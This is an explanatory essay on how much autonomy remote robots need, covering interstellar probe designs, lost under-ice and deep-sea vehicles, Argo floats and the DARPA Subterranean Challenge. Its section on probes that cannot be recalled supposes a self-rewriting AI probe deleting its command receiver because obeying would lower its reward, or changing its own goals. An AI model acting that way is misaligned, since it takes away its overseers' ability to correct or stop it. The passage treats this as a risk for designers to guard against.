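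In *To Boldly Go Where No Robots Have Gone Before*, Ono, Thakker and colleagues (2024) use EELS to argue that the first robot sent to a moon in the outer solar system must adapt after it arrives, starting with simple movements and trying harder ones as it learns about the ground. NASA learned about the Moon by trial and error, losing its first ten robotic missions there before it succeeded. It explored Mars in stages, using pictures from each mission to design the next. A flight to the outer solar system can take ten years, so nobody will send a long series of probes to each moon.

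They point to Perseverance's first attempt to collect a rock sample, in August 2021. Engineers had tested the drill more than 700 times on types of rock chosen with the help of earlier missions. The rock that Perseverance drilled was softer than any of them and crumbled to powder, leaving the sample tube empty. The example supports their claim that tests on Earth will miss things, but people had to work out what had happened and change the procedure. Nobody has yet shown that a robot could have done this, and a trial in a glacier shaft that engineers can inspect beforehand does not test that ability.

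### Four kinds of interstellar probe

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, so a probe there would receive Earth's answer about eight and a half years after sending a question. No spacecraft is on its way there. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) gives the most detailed account of the intelligence such a craft would need, and divides probes into four kinds.

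| Probe | Task | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a science programme planned on Earth | Recognise images and patterns in signals |
| Philosopher | Devise its own science programme | The Explorer's, and forming and testing hypotheses |
| Founder | Build habitats, and perhaps raise people from embryos | The Philosopher's, and finding materials, designing, building and checking |
| Ambassador | Make contact with extraterrestrial intelligence | The Philosopher's, and translation and conversation |

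To compare the four, they use a measure of general intelligence in which V is how well a machine can expect to do at a goal g in an environment μ:

score = sum of (weight of μ × weight of g × V), over all environments and goals

The weights reflect how likely or important each environment and goal is. An Explorer trained on our solar system would, they argue, score close to zero in surroundings unlike those it was trained on. This is an assumption, not a result, and it seems too strong. Gravity and light work the same way at Proxima Centauri, so software that can find a planet in a picture here should often find one there. It is more likely to fail at the Philosopher's job of recognising something that nobody thought to look for.

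For the Philosopher, Hein and Baxter suggest a theoretical design called a Gödel machine, which searches for proofs that changing its own program would earn it more reward and makes only the changes it can prove. They infer that it would do at least as well as an Explorer everywhere. But a valid proof can still lead to a bad change if it starts from a false assumption. Ariane 5's engineers reasoned correctly, but from the flight path of Ariane 4. A probe at another star would have many more chances to start from a false assumption about its surroundings.

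Hein and Baxter write that most missions consist of specific tasks, which narrow but capable AI could perform without human-level intelligence, and that general abilities become necessary for work as varied as the Founder's.

A probe's size also limits what its software can do. Breakthrough Starshot, a project announced in 2016 and on hold by 2025, proposed using lasers to push probes weighing a few grams to a fifth of the speed of light. At that speed, a probe would cover the distance from the Earth to the Sun in 42 minutes, so it would have a few hours at most for close observations, with no help from Earth. According to *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report Chapter 5* (2023), software in a fast flyby must detect the target, track it and re-aim the instruments. A Starshot probe could do little else, because it would have almost no power for computing and no engine to stop it. Better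 onboard decision-making could improve its pictures but not change its mission.

At the other extreme, Hein and Baxter estimated that a probe with the computing power of a human brain would weigh about 260 tonnes in the 2050s. The computers would weigh 40 tonnes, and the solar panels and the radiators for waste heat would weigh 100 tonnes each. They assumed that human-level AI would need as much energy as a simulation of a brain. That now looks too pessimistic, because a single server drawing about ten kilowatts can run a large language model. At their figure of one kilowatt per kilogram, the server's solar panels would weigh ten kilograms. The server would still have to survive decades of radiation.

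The panels in their design need starlight, so the main computer would be off for the whole journey between the stars. The advanced AI could explore the destination but could not deal with a fault along the way.

### Judgement, repair and goals

Calls for more intelligent probes tend to run together three powers that designers could grant separately: scientific judgement, self-repair and freedom to change goals.

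The Europa prototype used only narrow scientific judgement, ranking samples by rules that people had written. A Philosopher would need much more. It would have to notice that an observation did not fit any existing explanation, invent a new one and plan a test. The wait of eight and a half years between question and answer is a good reason to give it that ability. It could still send home its strangest observations and leave people to explain them, as long as it chose the right ones.

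The idea of self-repair is older. Project Daedalus, a study that the British Interplanetary Society published in 1978, designed an uncrewed ship to fly past Barnard's Star, six light years away, after a journey of about 50 years. Robots called wardens would maintain it on the way. Replacing a part with a spare is a fixed task, and the designers could list most of the faults that call for it. Working out an unfamiliar fault is much more open-ended. Voyager 1's memory repair depended on human insight, and its engineers had time for about 84 exchanges with the probe during that work. At Proxima Centauri's distance, that many exchanges would take more than 700 years, so isolation is a reason to put general reasoning on board.

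But neither of these requires freedom to change goals. Voyager's engineers invented a new method for an old purpose, returning readable data, and a probe could also invent new methods without changing its purpose. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) draws a similar distinction in its autonomy scale. At level 4, a spacecraft works with people on Earth to set the terms of its mission, while at level 5 it sets them itself and people check on it only occasionally. A Gödel machine would go further, since it could rewrite the function that defines success. Hein and Baxter call it an open question how anyone could then be sure it would not do harm.

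Distance gives one argument for flexible goals, since a probe might arrive to find that the planet it came to study does not exist. Its builders could prepare for this with a ranked list of alternatives, like the Europa lander's, or with a broad instruction to study whatever is most interesting. The broad instruction covers more surprises, but it leaves so much to interpretation that the machine comes close to choosing its own goal when it decides how to follow it.

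### Probes that nobody can recall

News of a mistake at Proxima Centauri would take more than four years to reach Earth, and a correction would take as long to get back. Hein and Baxter suggest that people could send improved software by radio, or even a whole new AI. This would work only while the probe still accepted commands. A machine that could rewrite all of its own code might remove the code that accepts them, either by accident or because it had calculated that obeying would reduce its reward. Builders could put the command receiver in separate hardware that the main computer cannot alter, but a repair robot able to replace any part of the ship could still alter the receiver.

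A probe may also drift from its purpose without anyone intending it. In Vernor Vinge's story *Long Shot* (1972), which Hein and Baxter discuss, the AI aboard a ship loses so much memory to failing parts that it forgets why it was sent, and a backup has to remind it. Voyager 1's failed memory chip is a milder, real example. Several protected copies of the instructions would guard against this kind of damage, but they would not stop a learning system from gradually interpreting the same instructions differently.

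The strongest objection concerns probes that copy themselves. In 1980 Robert Freitas described a version of Daedalus that would carry a small factory, build an industry at its destination and produce another probe. As Hein and Baxter note, he gave no details of the AI that would run the probe. Frank Tipler argued that such machines would make it cheap to explore the whole Galaxy, because their makers would pay only for the first.

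Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983, in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes. They worried about exponential growth. If a 100-tonne machine and all its descendants each made one copy per generation, their total mass would match that of all the stars in the Galaxy after about 120 generations. Real machines would spread more slowly because they would have to travel between stars and find suitable materials, but nobody could call them back.

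A builder could program the machines to stop after a set number of generations. But any copying error that disabled the limit would produce machines that kept multiplying, and these would soon outnumber the ones that stopped. Careful error checking could make such an error extremely rare in each copy, but a single one would be enough to start this growth, and the chance of one rises with the number of copies.

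Defenders of autonomous probes can answer that a machine light years away has almost nobody to harm. This is a good reply for an Explorer, because the worst likely outcome is the loss of the probe and its data. It is much weaker for the probes that need the most intelligence. A Founder might be responsible for children with no other adult to turn to, an Ambassador could reveal Earth's position to something hostile, and the descendants of a self-copying probe could come back.

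A probe may also harm life other than people. A lander could carry microbes from Earth to Europa, where they might damage the life that scientists hope to find, or be mistaken for it. To reduce this risk, the lander's designers gave it a heating system that sterilises the inside at the end of the mission. The system has its own power supply and commands, so it does not depend on the software that chooses the samples.

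## Robots under ice and in the deep ocean

Oceanographers also send robots to places where nobody can watch or step in. A research submarine costs far less than a lander, and one vehicle may make hundreds of dives, so its operators can count its faults and estimate how likely it is to be lost on the next dive. Operators have also lost several vehicles, and the causes they found help show whether smarter software would have saved those vehicles.

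### Finding the way without satellites

Satellite positioning depends on radio, so an underwater vehicle gets its last satellite fix at the surface. It then uses dead reckoning, estimating its position from its heading, its speed and the time since the fix. A gyrocompass gives the heading, and a Doppler velocity log gives the speed. The log sends beams of sound to the seabed and measures how much the vehicle's motion has shifted the pitch of the echoes.

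Small errors in heading and speed add up. Take a vehicle that travels 55 kilometres under the ice at 1.7 metres per second, a trip of nine hours. Suppose that its compass is wrong by 0.2 degrees and its velocity log by 0.2 per cent:

- Sideways error: 55,000 m × sin 0.2° ≈ 192 m
- Error along the track: 55,000 m × 0.002 = 110 m
- Total: √(192² + 110²) ≈ 221 m

If both errors stay constant, they largely cancel on the return trip, because the vehicle repeats them in the opposite direction. An undetected current is more dangerous. The velocity log works only within a few hundred metres of a surface that returns an echo. Beyond that range, the vehicle can measure its speed through the water but not the movement of the water itself. A steady sideways current of five centimetres per second would carry it 1.6 kilometres off course in nine hours, and another 1.6 kilometres during the return.

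Near a ship, sound can provide a position that doesn't drift. The ship sends a pulse and a device on the vehicle replies. The delay gives the distance, and differences in the reply's arrival time at several receivers give the direction. Marine Technology News' *Sonardyne USBL Systems Set Sail on Glacier Climate Mission* (2026) describes two such systems on a British expedition to Greenland in summer 2026, one on the research ship and one on a smaller boat. The team planned to use them to track and control several vehicles, including one nicknamed Boaty McBoatface, as they mapped a glacier's underwater face. The method suits work at the front of a glacier, but a vehicle tens of kilometres under an ice shelf will usually be out of range.

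### Scripts and abort rules

Operators write a script for each mission before launch. One script sent Autosub3, a 6.7-metre vehicle from Britain's National Oceanography Centre, 45 kilometres under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. There it travelled ten kilometres south and back, then ten kilometres north and back, covering each stretch once at 200 metres above the seabed and once at 100. It then returned to a safe meeting point, moving up and down between depths of 500 and 900 metres to sample the water. The vehicle used sonar to keep its height above the seabed, and on another mission it was programmed to turn back if the gap below the ice became too small.

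The script also lists reasons to abort the mission, such as a leak or a fault in the network connecting the onboard computers. In open water, the vehicle usually responds by dropping a weight and floating to the surface, where it can get a satellite fix and signal to the ship. Under an ice shelf, a vehicle that does this ends up pressed against the ice until its battery runs out.

In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, Brito and Griffiths asked eight outside experts to estimate the probability that each of 63 faults from Autosub3's early missions would have caused its loss in different waters. Their estimates averaged about 2 per cent in open water and 26 per cent under an ice shelf.

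The alternative under ice is to turn round and drive out. Autosub3 did this in January 2009, after it hit the ice 55 kilometres inside the cavity under Pine Island Glacier. Its collision avoidance had failed, which triggered an emergency response, and it returned to the meeting point with a damaged nose. But a retreat of that length needs hours of working propulsion, steering and navigation. The vehicle needs nearly everything it uses for its normal work, unlike a spacecraft in safe mode, which can switch most of its equipment off.

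A vehicle can also fail to surface in open water. During a trial, Autosub3's predecessor, Autosub2, drove into soft mud because its altimeter was faulty. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *Muddy Nose*, the vehicle scooped up so much mud that it was too heavy to rise even after dropping its weight. Its operators knew where it had stopped only because they were tracking it by sound.

### Two losses under the ice

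Autosub2 disappeared under Antarctica's Fimbul Ice Shelf on 16 February 2005. Griffiths and Trembanis report that it was under 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the shelf's edge. According to OceansWormley, a site on the history of British oceanography, the vehicle completed 166 missions. *Measurements beneath an Antarctic ice shelf using an autonomous underwater vehicle*, by Nicholls, Abrahamsen and colleagues, uses data from one of those missions, under the same shelf, to study one of the least explored parts of the ocean.

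Investigators could not recover the wreck, so they estimated the likelihood of each possible cause. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, found a loss of power and an abort command equally likely. If it was the abort command, a safety feature designed for open water would have stranded the vehicle. The inquiry put the probability that the underlying fault arose in manufacture or assembly at 52 per cent, in maintenance at 25 per cent and in design at 14 per cent. It recommended special attention to electrical connectors and wiring, which had already caused severe problems on a 2003 expedition.

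The inquiry also called the lack of a formal procedure for assessing technical risk a major management weakness. In response, the centre developed the method it later used to decide whether to send Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier.

The University of Gothenburg's vehicle, Ran, had a longer record under ice. It entered service in 2018 and a year later made the first measurements under Thwaites Glacier, one of the fastest-changing glaciers in Antarctica. In 2022 it spent 27 days exploring the cavity under the nearby Dotson Ice Shelf and travelled more than 1,000 kilometres, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. Its sonar produced the first detailed maps of the underside of a glacier.

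Ran returned to Dotson in early 2024 and, for unknown reasons, never reached its meeting point at the end of the last mission planned for the cruise. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration reports that searches with acoustic instruments, a helicopter and drones found nothing. It dates the loss to the first weekend of February, but a university statement, *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024), is dated 31 January, so the loss must have happened slightly earlier.

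Insurance and a donation are paying for the replacement, Ran II, which is due in the winter of 2026/27. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, it will have the same capacity as Ran, with better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies".

### Two losses in deep water

The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts lost two vehicles in ice-free water. One of them, the Autonomous Benthic Explorer (ABE), was among the first successful robots to work without a cable. It followed a programmed course and could avoid collisions with the seafloor by itself. After its launch in 1995, it became the first autonomous robot to map mid-ocean ridges in detail and the first to find hydrothermal vents, where hot, mineral-rich water comes out of the seabed.

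On 5 March 2010, ABE had just reached the seabed off Chile on its 222nd dive when all contact stopped. WHOI's *Pioneering Deep-Sea Robot Lost at Sea* (2010) gives the suspected cause as the implosion of one of the glass spheres that kept it buoyant. At 3,000 metres, one implosion would have shattered the other spheres and destroyed the communications equipment. It would also have destroyed all of ABE's independent systems for returning to the surface, because they were close to the spheres. WHOI had already retired ABE in favour of a newer vehicle, Sentry, but brought it back because Sentry was committed to another expedition.

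Nereus was a hybrid undersea vehicle that could run on its own or be piloted through a thin optical fibre. In 2009 it reached the deepest point in the ocean, in the Mariana Trench. On 9 May 2014 its five video feeds went black while it was 9,990 metres down in the Kermadec Trench, off New Zealand. The crew were disappointed but not alarmed, because the feeds went black at the end of every dive, when the crew cut the fibre.

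Nereus had timers to release its weights without a command after 30 minutes and again after six hours. The ship also sent abort codes by sound. Nothing came up until almost 13 hours later, when the crew saw pieces of the vehicle floating past. According to a timeline from UNOLS, which coordinates American research ships, someone below decks had heard two loud sounds at about the time contact ended, followed by many smaller ones like popping corn. WHOI's *FAQ* (2014) concludes that part of the vehicle probably imploded.

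A pilot was controlling Nereus when it was lost, so lack of supervision was not the cause. WHOI then analysed the possible failures, concentrating on the parts that could implode, and internal and external reviewers looked at the project's management and procedures (UNOLS). Physics Today's *Destroyed deep-sea exploration vehicle will not be replaced* (2015) reports that WHOI decided not to build another Nereus and put the insurance money into several lower-risk projects.

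WHOI has since returned to extreme depths with a different design, Deep Venture, an autonomous vehicle built with JPL and rated for 11,000 metres. In June 2026 it dived to about 6,000 metres near Bermuda to scout for a crewed submersible, according to Ocean News & Technology's *Deep Venture AUV Reaches Full Ocean Depth In WHOI-JPL Collaboration* (2026).

### Putting a number on the risk

Autosub3 had never been under an ice shelf when its operators began planning the Pine Island Glacier expedition, so they couldn't calculate the risk by counting past losses. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, describe a method that combines the vehicle's fault history with expert judgement. It works as follows:

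1. Engineers list every fault from earlier missions and the distance at which it occurred.
2. Experts estimate the chance that each fault would have led to the vehicle's loss in a given environment, such as under an ice shelf.
3. Analysts average the answers, keeping optimistic and pessimistic experts in separate groups.
4. They combine the averages into a curve that gives the chance of surviving to any distance.

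The curve comes from a formula in which P is the experts' chance of loss for a fault, and n is the number of entries in the history that reach at least as far as that fault:

S(r) = product of (1 − P/n), over all faults up to distance r

If 20 entries reach ten kilometres, and a fault there has a 50 per cent chance of causing a loss, the fault multiplies the chance of survival by 1 − 0.5/20, or 0.975. In the optimistic version for ice shelves, survival fell by about ten percentage points in the first 30 kilometres and about two in the next 70. Faults tended to appear early, so the team could reduce the risk by first running the vehicle for a set distance in open water, where they could watch and recover it.

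The centre's director decided in advance what chance of losing the vehicle was acceptable for each version of the expedition. The first estimates of the chance of loss were far higher than these limits.

| Planned missions | Acceptable chance of loss | First estimate | Monitored distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum set, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
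| Full set, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full set, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

Monitoring alone did not close the gap, so the team also redesigned a part that had failed and removed that mission's faults from the calculation. They also assumed that the vehicle would complete ten short trials without a fault. These steps depend heavily on whether a repair worked, and Brito and Dawson (2020) later pointed out that nobody had studied how reliably experts can judge this.

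The expedition found no sea ice in front of the glacier. Autosub3 completed three missions under the ice before the collision on the fourth, which the centre's own experts judged had carried a 58 per cent chance of losing the vehicle. That mission had also discovered a ridge on the seabed about 300 metres high, and the scientists wanted two more missions to study it. The analysts added the new faults to the history and fitted a smooth curve to it, with distance x in kilometres:

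S(x) = exp(−(x/3055)^0.5716)

The exponent is less than one, which means that the risk per kilometre falls as the vehicle goes on. The chance of losing the vehicle before 100 kilometres, if it has already survived 48, is

1 − S(100)/S(48) = 1 − 0.868/0.911 ≈ 4.7%

Over two missions this comes to about 9 per cent, the figure that Brito and Griffiths report. The director approved both.

That calculation counts the 48 monitored kilometres as part of the 100. If the vehicle covers 48 kilometres in open water and then another 100 under the ice, the same curve gives a risk of 1 − S(148)/S(48), or about 8 per cent for one mission and 15 per cent for two. The first of the two missions covered 157 kilometres, about 110 of them under the ice, so this second calculation is probably closer to the risk the centre took. Without monitoring, the curve gives a risk of 13 per cent for each 100-kilometre mission.

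Both missions succeeded, and Autosub3 covered 510 kilometres under the ice during the expedition. Two successes were likely whether the risk was 9 or 15 per cent, so they don't show that the estimate was accurate. The experts also disagreed widely. The most confident put the average chance of loss from a fault under an ice shelf at 7 per cent, and the least confident put it at 39 per cent. Still, the team had to write down its assumptions to use the method, and through it found an easy precaution that substantially reduced the risk.

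### Floats that put off surfacing

Argo floats have far fewer decisions to make than Autosub3. About 4,000 of them drift through the world's oceans, usually a kilometre down. They have no propeller and rise or sink by pumping oil between an internal tank and an external bladder, which changes their volume. About every ten days, a float sinks to two kilometres and then rises to the surface, measuring temperature and salinity on the way. It sends the results by satellite and sinks again.

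In polar winters a rising float could smash its antenna against sea ice. Researchers at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute developed a rule to prevent this. As the float rises from 50 to 20 metres below the surface, it takes the median of its temperature readings. If the median is below about −1.79 °C, close to the freezing point of seawater, ice is probably overhead, so the float stores its data and goes back down. It tries again on each cycle, sometimes for months, until the ice melts.

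The rule can be wrong, because very cold water sometimes has no ice above it and drifting ice can cover warmer water. But a false alarm only delays the data, since a float can wait safely at depth. The float doesn't have to recognise ice, plan a route or navigate back to a base.

One float spent about eight months drifting under the Denman and Shackleton ice shelves in East Antarctica. Australian researchers reported in December 2025 that it had resurfaced with its measurements. It could not determine its position under the ice, so they later worked out its approximate path by comparing the depths at which it had bumped into the ice with satellite estimates of the ice's thickness.

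### Would smarter vehicles have survived?

Stronger buoyancy spheres and housings might have saved ABE and Nereus, but better software could not have helped once an implosion had destroyed their equipment. Nor could it have helped Autosub2 if the vehicle lost power, because the software would have stopped too. If an abort command stranded Autosub2, an instruction to drive out from under the ice might have brought it back, provided the original fault had not disabled its motor or steering. Engineers could write that instruction in advance, as they did for Autosub3.

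The experts' lists of Autosub3's worst faults also favour reliability over intelligence. The optimists and pessimists agreed on three of their top five:

| Fault | Chance of loss under an ice shelf |
|---|---|
| A loose line jammed the propulsion motor | 83–98% |
| A network failure cut off one of the control units | 73–76% |
| The vehicle headed off uncontrolled after engineers removed an instrument | 65–78% |

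Smarter software could not have untangled the line from the motor, because the vehicle had no arms, or steered the vehicle once the network stopped carrying its commands. It might have helped with the third fault by working out which measurement was missing. A more thorough test after the engineers removed the instrument might also have found that problem.

Another Autosub3 accident makes a better case for onboard diagnosis. In the Celtic Sea, a faulty navigation sensor sent the vehicle in the wrong direction, and it hit the seabed and became tangled in a discarded fishing net, as the National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* describes. The crew located it from its emergency beacon, and another ship recovered it a few weeks later. Software that compared the sensor's readings with those of other sensors might have detected the fault in time. Livingstone performed this kind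 of diagnosis aboard Deep Space 1 using a model of the spacecraft's known parts, and it doesn't require a general-purpose agent.

Of the lost vehicles, Ran is the one that general intelligence might have saved, if only because nobody can rule it out. Ran may have entered a part of the cavity that its programmed instructions did not allow for, and a more capable system might have found another way out. It may equally have had an electrical fault that no software could overcome. The University of Gothenburg evidently expects some benefit from better emergency decision-making, since it ordered this for Ran II, but it has not linked the upgrade to a cause of the loss.

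A better link could help in more situations than better software, at least over moderate distances. Ordinary cable-controlled robots working from an icebreaker can explore only within about 500 metres of the ship, because moving ice drags the ship along and can damage the cable. WHOI designed Nereid Under Ice to unspool up to 20 kilometres of light optical fibre, which gives a pilot live pictures and control. Autosub2 was about 15 kilometres in when it disappeared, so a 20-kilometre fibre could in principle have reached it. The pilot still could not have restored its power, but the data would probably have shown investigators what had failed. Autosub3's missions went much too far for such a fibre.

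Owners can accept these risks because nobody is aboard and most of the harm falls on the owners themselves. The National Oceanography Centre based its acceptable chance of loss on what the vehicle cost to buy, operate and replace. Nereus cost about 8 million dollars to develop, and WHOI put its replacement cost at 3.1 million. It was insured, and its loss injured nobody. But insurance could not make up for the scientists' lost access to the deepest water. Timothy Shank, who led the Nereus expedition, said that the loss put more than a third of the ocean's depth range beyond their reach. Anna Wåhlin, who led Ran's expeditions, had known that the vehicle might not come back from under the ice, but thought that was a better end than gathering dust in a garage.

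## Robots in caves, tunnels and disaster sites

Rock and concrete block radio, so a robot exploring a mine or a collapsed building can lose contact with its operator after a few turns. But it can often get back into range within minutes, whereas Autosub3 needed hours to get out from under Pine Island Glacier. It can also drop small radio relays along its route. The operator is therefore out of reach only for short periods, and engineers have to decide how the operator and the robot should divide the work when contact is intermittent.

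Engineers tried many answers in the Subterranean Challenge, an 82-million-dollar contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2018 to 2021.

### Forty objects in an hour

Earlier rounds took place in a research coal mine and an unused nuclear power plant. The final, in September 2021, was in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky, where DARPA had built a course that joined tunnels, city-like rooms with staircases, and caves. Smoke machines started when robots came near, and a hidden mechanism could close an opening behind them.

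*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's rules. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including backpacks, phones, rooms full of carbon dioxide and warm mannequins that stood for survivors. A team earned one point each time it correctly named an object and reported its position to within five metres. Teams could send only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing.

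Only one person per team, the Human Supervisor, could communicate with the robots once they had entered the course. DARPA imposed this limit to push teams towards greater autonomy. Supervision was impossible when rock cut the link, and even when the link worked, the supervisor often had too many robots to attend to. A real rescue service could ease the second problem by hiring more people.

| Team | Points out of 40 | Share found |
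|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 | 57.5% |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 | 57.5% |
| MARBLE | 18 | 45% |
| Explorer | 17 | 42.5% |
| CoSTAR | 13 | 32.5% |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 | 17.5% |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 | 5% |
| Robotika | 2 | 5% |

CERBERUS, a partnership of American and European universities and companies, finished its run a few hours before CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency. The two teams tied, and the tie-break favoured the team that scored its last point earlier in its one-hour run. CERBERUS scored its last point with more than a minute left and CSIRO with less than 30 seconds left, so CERBERUS won the first prize of two million dollars and CSIRO the second prize of one million.

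The best teams missed 17 of the 40 objects. Finding the other 23 and producing a map in an hour would be very useful as a first look at a place too dangerous to enter, but rescuers could not call off a search for survivors on that evidence. CERBERUS also used all 45 of its reports, 22 of which scored no points. In a real mine, each wrong report might send a rescue team into danger for no reason. Each team had one run on a course that DARPA had deliberately made hard, so the result is weak evidence of how the same robots would do in an ordinary tunnel.

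### How the robots explored

CERBERUS relied mainly on four ANYmals, four-legged robots about the size of a large dog. Each one worked through the same steps:

1. It measured the distance to the surrounding walls with a laser scanner. Its computer lined up each scan with the map so far, which showed how far the robot had moved, and then added the new scan to the map. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping. Cameras and motion sensors helped where the laser could mislead, as in a smooth corridor that looks the same all the way along.
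2. A planner looked for safe paths that would reveal unmapped space. When it had finished with one area, it sent the robot to a frontier, a place where the mapped space ended and the unknown began.
3. A second, more cautious planner checked the path against a map of the ground's height and refused any part that the legs could not manage.
4. A neural network, trained on about 40,000 pictures that people had labelled by hand, looked for the objects in the camera images. The robot found phones by their Bluetooth signals and gas with a chemical sensor.
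5. When the robot was in radio range, it sent its map and its finds to the supervisor. Otherwise it stored them until it returned.

Two of the four ANYmals carried four relays each and could release them on command. A wheeled rover unrolled a 300-metre optical fibre and parked where the three parts of the course met, to serve as a radio hub. Robots from another team, Explorer, dropped relays automatically when the signal weakened or a robot was about to lose its line of sight.

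The two leading teams differed most in how their robots shared information. Each CERBERUS robot worked only from its own map and the supervisor's commands, so two robots could report the same object. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023) explain in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* that CSIRO gave all its robots the same kind of laser scanner and mapping software. Robots that came within range of each other exchanged maps, and the software used the combined map to divide the remaining work among them.

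CSIRO's robots also carried each other's data. During the final run, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot fell and could not continue. Another robot passed close enough to copy its data and later delivered them to the base. Those data produced the point that CSIRO scored in the last seconds, which it needed for the tie. By contrast, the undersea vehicle Ran's last measurements were lost when it disappeared.

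In an earlier round, Coordinated Robotics had only four months to prepare and relied mainly on remote control, with very little autonomy in its robots. The operator drove a robot into the course by video until the link could no longer carry the picture, then backed it up to where the signal was good and left it there as a relay so the next robot could go farther. The method worked, but only one robot could move at a time.

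### What the supervisor decided

CERBERUS's supervisor chose which area each robot would explore, when to release relays and which finds to report to DARPA. He could also send a robot to a specific point on the map, but the team treated this as a last resort.

The supervisor decided how long a robot could stay out of contact. A robot without permission to leave radio range retraced its steps as soon as it lost the link. A robot with permission could explore for a set time, from 5 to 13 minutes in the final, before it had to turn back, so it might be gone for up to twice that long. Tranzatto and colleagues think these short trips worked better than sending robots away for most of the hour would have.

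CERBERUS's supervisor authorised exploration in advance, but only for a few minutes at a time, and looked at the results before authorising more. Perseverance's engineers, by contrast, had to prepare for its whole descent before it began. A bad decision by the supervisor could waste a quarter of an hour without necessarily wasting the whole run.

The supervisor also earned points that the software would have missed. The robots had found two objects but misidentified them, and he corrected the names before reporting them. He spotted a third object in a live camera picture. Losing the points for any one of the three would have put CERBERUS in second place.

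*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) tests more directly what an operator adds. CSIRO's team ran 16 search missions, some with an operator and some without. With an operator, the robots found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety incidents. In routine conditions, however, they did about equally well without one. The operator seems to have helped mainly by steering robots to promising areas and through places where the software tended to fail.

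### Stuck robots and an overloaded supervisor

Two of CERBERUS's robots got stuck in nearly the same way in the final. Both were crossing ground they had already covered when a new obstacle blocked their way. Their recovery software instructed them to go back along their earlier path, which the obstacle also blocked, and only the supervisor could cancel that instruction. ANYmal 4 was in radio range, so he cancelled the instruction and sent the robot to explore elsewhere. ANYmal 1 was out of range and stayed stuck for the rest of the run, and he didn't realise that it was still working.

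The team had given the robots a fallback that relied on the supervisor, who might be unreachable when they needed him. A rule to give up after a few failed attempts and look for another route would probably have freed ANYmal 1. Engineers could have written that rule in advance if they had expected the map to change behind a robot.

| Robot | Distance | Minutes on the course | Minutes working | Points |
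|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal 1 | 240 m | 57 | 18 | 8 |
| ANYmal 2 | 687 m | 60 | 41 | 8 |
| ANYmal 3 | 311 m | 47 | 16 | 1 |
| ANYmal 4 | 500 m | 50 | 29 | 6 |

Together, the four robots worked for about 104 of their 214 minutes on the course. They lost some of the remaining time to obstacles and some because the supervisor was too busy to keep them all occupied.

False and repeated detections made this worse. DARPA had defined a gas-filled room as one with at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, but the team set its alarm at 1,500 so that robots would detect leaks from farther away. ANYmal 4 sent 30 carbon dioxide reports in five minutes, because its estimate of the source moved whenever it took a new reading. The supervisor had to work through the queue while directing the other robots, and he scored nothing between the 15th and 33rd minutes. In the last seven minutes he was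 so busy choosing which finds to report that he gave the robots no new areas to explore.

Switching robots also took him several seconds each time, because he had to request the new robot's map and wait for it. He released only three of the eight relays. Tranzatto and colleagues say this was partly because the robots could work without a link and partly because he lacked time to think about where to put the relays.

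CoSTAR, the team led by JPL, had the same problem. *NeBula* (2021), its account of the earlier rounds, says that one person supervising a large team of robots is a bottleneck even when the robots are close to the entrance and the link works. CoSTAR used a program called Copilot to take over some of the supervisor's tasks and give prompts about others. According to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), the team modelled its control screen on strategy games such as *StarCraft*, in which one player directs many units.

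Most of the other failures were less dramatic:

- In a practice run, a robot caught its foot in a railway track, drew too much current as it tried to go on, and shut down.
- CERBERUS launched a drone to search the upper part of the cave. It explored the space above the starting area instead, because the software had no way to mark that space as off limits, and a safety pilot had to land it.
- In earlier trials, CSIRO's tracked robots burned out motors when a track lost its grip and the software kept spinning it to get free.
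- The Bluetooth scanner with which CSIRO's robots searched for phones interfered with the team's own radio network. The team found this only after the second round and removed the scanner.

Errors in position did less harm. During the run, the average errors of CERBERUS's robots ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 metres, well within the five metres allowed. The program at the base that combined their maps performed badly because it relied on visual landmarks and one section began with a long, bare white corridor, so the supervisor soon switched to each robot's own estimate of its position. With more time after the event, the program reduced the average error to below 0.4 metres for every robot.

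Fixing these faults required either better software for specific tasks or a second person at the base, but the rules allowed only one person there. An assistant who only sorted gas reports might have saved the supervisor most of his 18 unproductive minutes.

### Remote control at Fukushima

Robots have had much less autonomy in real disasters. After the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, radiation kept people out of parts of the reactor buildings, so the plant's owner, TEPCO, sent in robots. People controlled nearly all of them remotely, often through a cable because thick concrete walls blocked radio.

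The cables also caused losses. In October 2011 a Japanese robot called Quince was inspecting the second reactor's building when its cable snagged, and its operators could not get it out. In 2015 a snake-like robot became stuck inside the first reactor's containment vessel after about ten metres. Radiation was the other main danger. In February 2017 TEPCO had to withdraw a cleaning robot from the second reactor after about two hours because its camera was failing. A week later, an inspection robot called Scorpion stalled before reaching its target, and TEPCO left it there.

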